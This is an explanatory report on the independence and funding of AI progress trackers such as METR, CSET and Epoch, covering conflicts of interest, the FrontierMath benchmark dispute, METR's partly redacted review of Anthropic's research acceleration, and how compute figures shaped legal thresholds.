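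A company can publish a model's loss without revealing how much compute it used. But loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The two companies also measure loss on different text, so their curves are not directly comparable.

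### An evaluator with internal data

In 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and published its own conclusions. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report.

METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

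The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought the gap might exist because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, but said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

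*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had internal data, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders could not have tested this, because their estimates could be off by a factor of ten, which is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic's compute growth had sped up over a single year. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

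METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

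Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so another analyst might have reached a different conclusion. Secrecy had been less of a problem earlier in the year, when METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting without authorization at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

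The agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose that it had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

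## How independent were the new trackers, and who relied on them?

No AI company owned CSET or Epoch, but both had ties to the companies they measured. The charity that paid for most of their work had also funded OpenAI, a senior CSET employee sat on OpenAI's board, and both groups got help from people who had worked on OpenAI's trend studies. Epoch later took money from OpenAI itself. There is no sign that these ties changed the compute estimates, which anyone could check. The ties damaged trust in Epoch's mathematics benchmark more, because most of its problems were secret.

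CSET belongs to Georgetown University. Epoch started under Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that handled its legal and administrative work, and is now an independent nonprofit. But a group that no company owns can still depend on companies for money, staff, expert advice or data.

### One charity funded all three

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, made large grants to OpenAI, CSET and Epoch:

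| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | General support for three years |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch and first five years |
| CSET | Later grant | $42 million | Operations through 2025 |
| Epoch | June 2022 | $1.96 million | General support |
| Epoch | February 2023 to October 2026 | $45.9 million | Eight more grants, mostly general support |

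Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was still running when Amodei and Hernandez published their post in May 2018. OpenAI had other large sources of money, and Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to gain more from the partnership than from the funding. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

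CSET depended on Open Philanthropy much more than OpenAI did. According to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, the $42 million grant brought CSET's total funding to more than $100 million, most of which came from the two grants in the table. When Open Philanthropy made the first grant, it wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, left, but it made the later one under his successor, Dewey Murdick. CSET also had smaller donors. The Hewlett Foundation lists a $3 million grant in March 2022 to the CyberAI program. Lohn and Musser, who worked in that program, had published their compute report two months earlier.

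Epoch's dependence on Open Philanthropy began before Epoch was founded, since Open Philanthropy was already funding Jaime Sevilla when he and his colleagues wrote their 2022 paper. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the organization, $1.96 million, in June 2022, according to its *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. In its 2022 impact report, Epoch asked donors for $6.07 million to cover the two years from October 2023. Open Philanthropy alone gave $6.9 million in April 2023.

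Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. By October 2026 Epoch's main donor, a charity, had given $47.8 million, about 96% of the listed donations whose size Epoch discloses. Papers with Code closed while Facebook owned it, although nobody had corrupted its scores, and Epoch would face a similar risk of closing if its main donor lost interest.

CSET predicted a slowdown, and Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth than OpenAI had. As a donor, Open Philanthropy might instead have preferred evidence of very fast progress, because it wanted policymakers to take the risks of advanced AI seriously, though it also worried that CSET might attract premature regulation.

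Open Philanthropy probably had more influence on the questions Epoch AI chose. When Epoch introduced itself in 2022, it named Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy as one of its two advisers. Epoch mainly studied when AI would transform society, which Open Philanthropy also wanted to know. One of Epoch's first articles explained a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher.

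### Payments from AI companies

Epoch AI has also worked for companies whose models it tracks. It lists projects since 2024 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Most involved building tests or evaluating models, and the one for Anthropic was a small pilot. Other clients include Stanford's AI Index, the British government, the European Union's AI Office and two investment firms.

Epoch AI says that when it chooses clients, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. But it doesn't publish what each client paid, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income comes from AI companies. Epoch also says it has written private reports for clients including ARIA, a British government research agency, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological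 risks.

Epoch invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects them to gain value if AI advances quickly, which is when it thinks its work would matter most. The hedge is sensible for a nonprofit, but it gives Epoch a small financial interest in the industry whose growth it forecasts.

### A CSET director on OpenAI's board

OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September 2021 that Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy, was joining its board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy before helping to start CSET, and kept her CSET job while on the board.

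CSET published Lohn and Musser's report four months after the announcement. The acknowledgments don't mention Toner, and nothing suggests that she shaped its conclusions. But even if she never read the report, she had a conflict of interest, because she helped run an organization that analyzed AI companies while she shared responsibility for governing one of them.

The conflict became public over a different paper, *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner and her co-authors published through CSET in October 2023. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticized the hype ChatGPT had generated and praised Anthropic, which had initially held back its own chatbot.

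Futurism describes an email, seen by The New York Times, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded Toner, writing that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The Decoder relays a New Yorker report, based on one unnamed source, that Altman then tried to turn other directors against her. The board dismissed Altman that November but reinstated him within days. By 27 November, Axios (2023) was calling Toner a former board member.

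Toner's positions at CSET and on OpenAI's board therefore did not stop CSET from criticizing OpenAI, but they gave OpenAI's chief executive a reason to object to CSET's research and a way to pressure one of its authors.

### Readers from the laboratories

Lohn and Musser thanked five people for feedback and assistance, including Girish Sastry, who worked on OpenAI's 2019 addendum, and Jared Kaplan, by then a co-founder of Anthropic. Sevilla and colleagues also thanked Sastry, along with Danny Hernandez and Jack Clark.

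This may have been ordinary expert checking. Few people outside the companies had estimated the compute of a large training run, and a reader who had could quickly spot a bad assumption. The published results also suggest that the readers did not impose a shared view. Sastry helped with both reports, which came out within weeks of each other, yet they gave different estimates of how fast compute had been growing.

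On the other reading, the outsiders still depended on the people they were meant to replace. Much of CSET's argument came from its readers' own work. CSET took the growth rate from OpenAI, the compute needed for larger models from Kaplan's scaling laws, and the speed of large clusters from a paper by Deepak Narayanan, whom it also thanked. Researchers can easily tell when someone misuses their work, but they are less likely to doubt the work itself. The growth rate and the scaling laws turned out to be the weakest parts of the report.

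Neither set of acknowledgments shows what each person read or whether the authors took the advice. Kaplan may have warned CSET about the limits of his scaling laws. In any case, the circle of people involved was small. Neil Thompson of MIT commented on CSET's report and advised Epoch, and in December 2025 Sastry gave Epoch $100,000 for robotics research. Because of these ties, agreement between the two groups was not fully independent confirmation.

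### The FrontierMath dispute

The most serious challenge to Epoch's independence concerned FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch introduced it in November 2024 and kept almost all the problems private, because a model trained on the answers would score well without being good at mathematics.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of the benchmark's problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, and it still didn't say that OpenAI had access to the problems. That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on an online forum that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. The Decoder reported that, according to the post, more than 60 mathematicians had contributed.

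Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It had the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.
- Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

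The contract explains only part of the secrecy. Epoch told some contributors that an AI company was paying, and it acknowledged that it could have told all of them without naming the company.

One of the critics' two charges was that OpenAI had gained an unfair advantage. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of claims about human-level AI, who demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that OpenAI had agreed not to use it in training, but the agreement was only verbal. Even without training on the problems, a company that can run a test whenever it likes can compare many versions of a model and keep the best one, an option OpenAI's competitors did not have.

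The other charge was that Epoch had misled people. Besiroglu apologized for this. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose such arrangements to the public.

Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch test o3 independently. Epoch did test the version that OpenAI released to the public, and it scored about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* dates the result to 18 April 2025. The gap does not prove that OpenAI misreported its score, because OpenAI seems to have used a version with more computing power and the two tests covered different sets of problems. Romer was partly right, since Epoch's test did not cover the version behind the December announcement, but Epoch did publish an unwelcome result about a company that was paying it.

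Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a June 2026 update to fix errors in 42% of the problems. Only 12 of the revised benchmark's 338 problems are public, so most outsiders could not have found the errors themselves. By contrast, anyone can open a model's entry in Epoch's compute dataset and redo the arithmetic.

### Leaving Epoch to automate work

In April 2025 Besiroglu announced a start-up called Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two other Epoch researchers. Its stated goal was to fully automate the economy. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that Barnett had already left Epoch, while the other two planned to stay for another month or so.

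The departures mattered because Besiroglu and Erdil had produced some of Epoch's best-known measurements. Besiroglu co-wrote the 2022 compute paper, and he and Erdil wrote Epoch's study of algorithmic progress in image models. The head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the move nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been helping to develop more capable models.

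Some of this anger came from people who had assumed Epoch shared their goals. Epoch says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good and that its staff are divided on the question. It also acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI. Sevilla, its director, has said he became more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more. Donors who supported Epoch mainly to reduce that risk could reasonably feel disappointed, but his change of opinion does not make Epoch's measurements wrong.

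The financial conflict is more relevant to the figures. Someone who plans to raise money for an AI company has a reason to publish evidence that AI will soon be very valuable. There is no evidence that any of the three wrote earlier papers with Mechanize in mind. Their image study gave a wide interval, and Epoch's 2025 estimate of compute growth matched the one from 2022.

### Who used the figures?

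Researchers, journalists and international bodies began using Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 compute paper within months. In June 2022 Epoch AI noted that Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had all featured it. The paper is still Epoch's most cited, and Our World in Data still publishes charts based on Epoch's counts.

Stanford's AI Index worked with Epoch on a report about the cost of developing AI, which gave Epoch's figures a much larger audience. When the same estimate appears in both the AI Index and Epoch's own work, it comes from one piece of research, so one source does not independently confirm the other.

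People with very different views have used the data. According to Sevilla, Epoch's work was relied on heavily by two well-known forecasts of extremely rapid progress, *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Sevilla disagreed with both. Aschenbrenner later gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new Epoch benchmark.

Influence on governments is harder to establish. Epoch lists consultations for Britain's technology department in 2024 and 2025 and for the EU's AI Office in 2026. These show that officials valued its advice enough to pay for it, but they don't show that the advice changed any decision. The EU work came too late to affect the threshold in the AI Act, which lawmakers had adopted in 2024.

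The two best-known legal thresholds, 10^26 operations in President Biden's order of October 2023 and 10^25 in the AI Act, are set in training compute, the measure that OpenAI and then Epoch had made familiar. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, the strongest model of early 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one, so the American rule applied only to larger models still to come. Lawmakers may have chosen the thresholds with GPT-4 in mind, but they could have reached a round power of ten from anyone's rough guess about its compute.

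Epoch's growth rates are useful for judging how long such a threshold will last. The American threshold of 10^26 operations is 2.3 doublings above GPT-4's training compute. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as in OpenAI's old trend, the largest model would have reached the threshold in November 2023, within weeks of Biden's order. With a doubling every 5.2 months, it would have reached it in about March 2024. Epoch AI is willing to do this kind of calculation for policymakers, such as estimating how many developers a threshold would affect, but it does not recommend or lobby for policies.

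CSET makes recommendations, and besides being cited, it could also reach officials through briefings and former employees in government. Murdick told The Hoya that CSET had been "impacting how things are going" and treated the $42 million grant as validation of its work. A renewed grant shows that the donor was satisfied, but it is weak evidence that Congress or the White House acted on any particular report.

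Insiders' continued collaboration with outside researchers may be the clearest sign that they took the outside work seriously. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that governments could use compute to oversee AI because it is easier to detect and measure than data or algorithms. Its lead authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Cambridge, included Sastry and Lennart Heim, an author of the 2022 compute paper. The 2022 paper's acknowledgments name Sastry and two other lead authors, Haydn Belfield and Markus Anderljung. After OpenAI stopped publishing its own compute trend, people there were still writing about compute with the people whose work had replaced it.

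### Public data or separation from the companies?

Open data and methods seem to have done more to build trust in the compute figures than independence from the laboratories did. OpenAI had an obvious interest in its 2018 estimate, but it published its methods, and outsiders using more models found almost the same doubling time for the same years. CSET had no product to sell, yet it repeated an outdated growth rate. Because Lohn and Musser posted their calculations on GitHub, anyone could enter a slower rate and see how much the projected dates changed.

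A nonprofit ran FrontierMath, but the public could see neither its contract with the funder nor most of the problems, and had to rely on a verbal promise between the nonprofit and the funder. There was good reason to keep the problems private, but much less reason to conceal who had paid for them.

An evaluator's separation from the companies it evaluates still matters when outsiders cannot reproduce its results. Readers of a private benchmark, or of METR's partly redacted study of Anthropic, have to judge whether the evaluator would publish something the company disliked. Epoch's lower score for o3 is useful evidence that Epoch would. Open notes on compute estimates help less than they did in 2022 because companies no longer disclose many of the inputs. Readers can follow Epoch's reasoning about a Claude model, but only Anthropic can check whether the estimate is right.
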